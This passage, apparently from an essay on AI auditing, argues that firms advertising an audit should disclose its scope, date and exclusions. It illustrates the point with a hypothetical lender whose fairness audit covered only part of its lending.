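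A rule about advertising might help more. It could require companies that mention an audit to state its scope, date and main exclusions in the same place. The date matters because systems change quickly. Desai points to a new service from the accountants' association AICPA and the firm AIUC that includes retesting AI agents every quarter. Under such a rule, if the lender advertised that it was "independently audited for fairness", it would have to add that the auditor had compared two ethnic groups in mortgage approvals from March to May, and had not tested for sex or age or looked at car loans. Customers would find this less impressive, and some might ask about what the audit left out.
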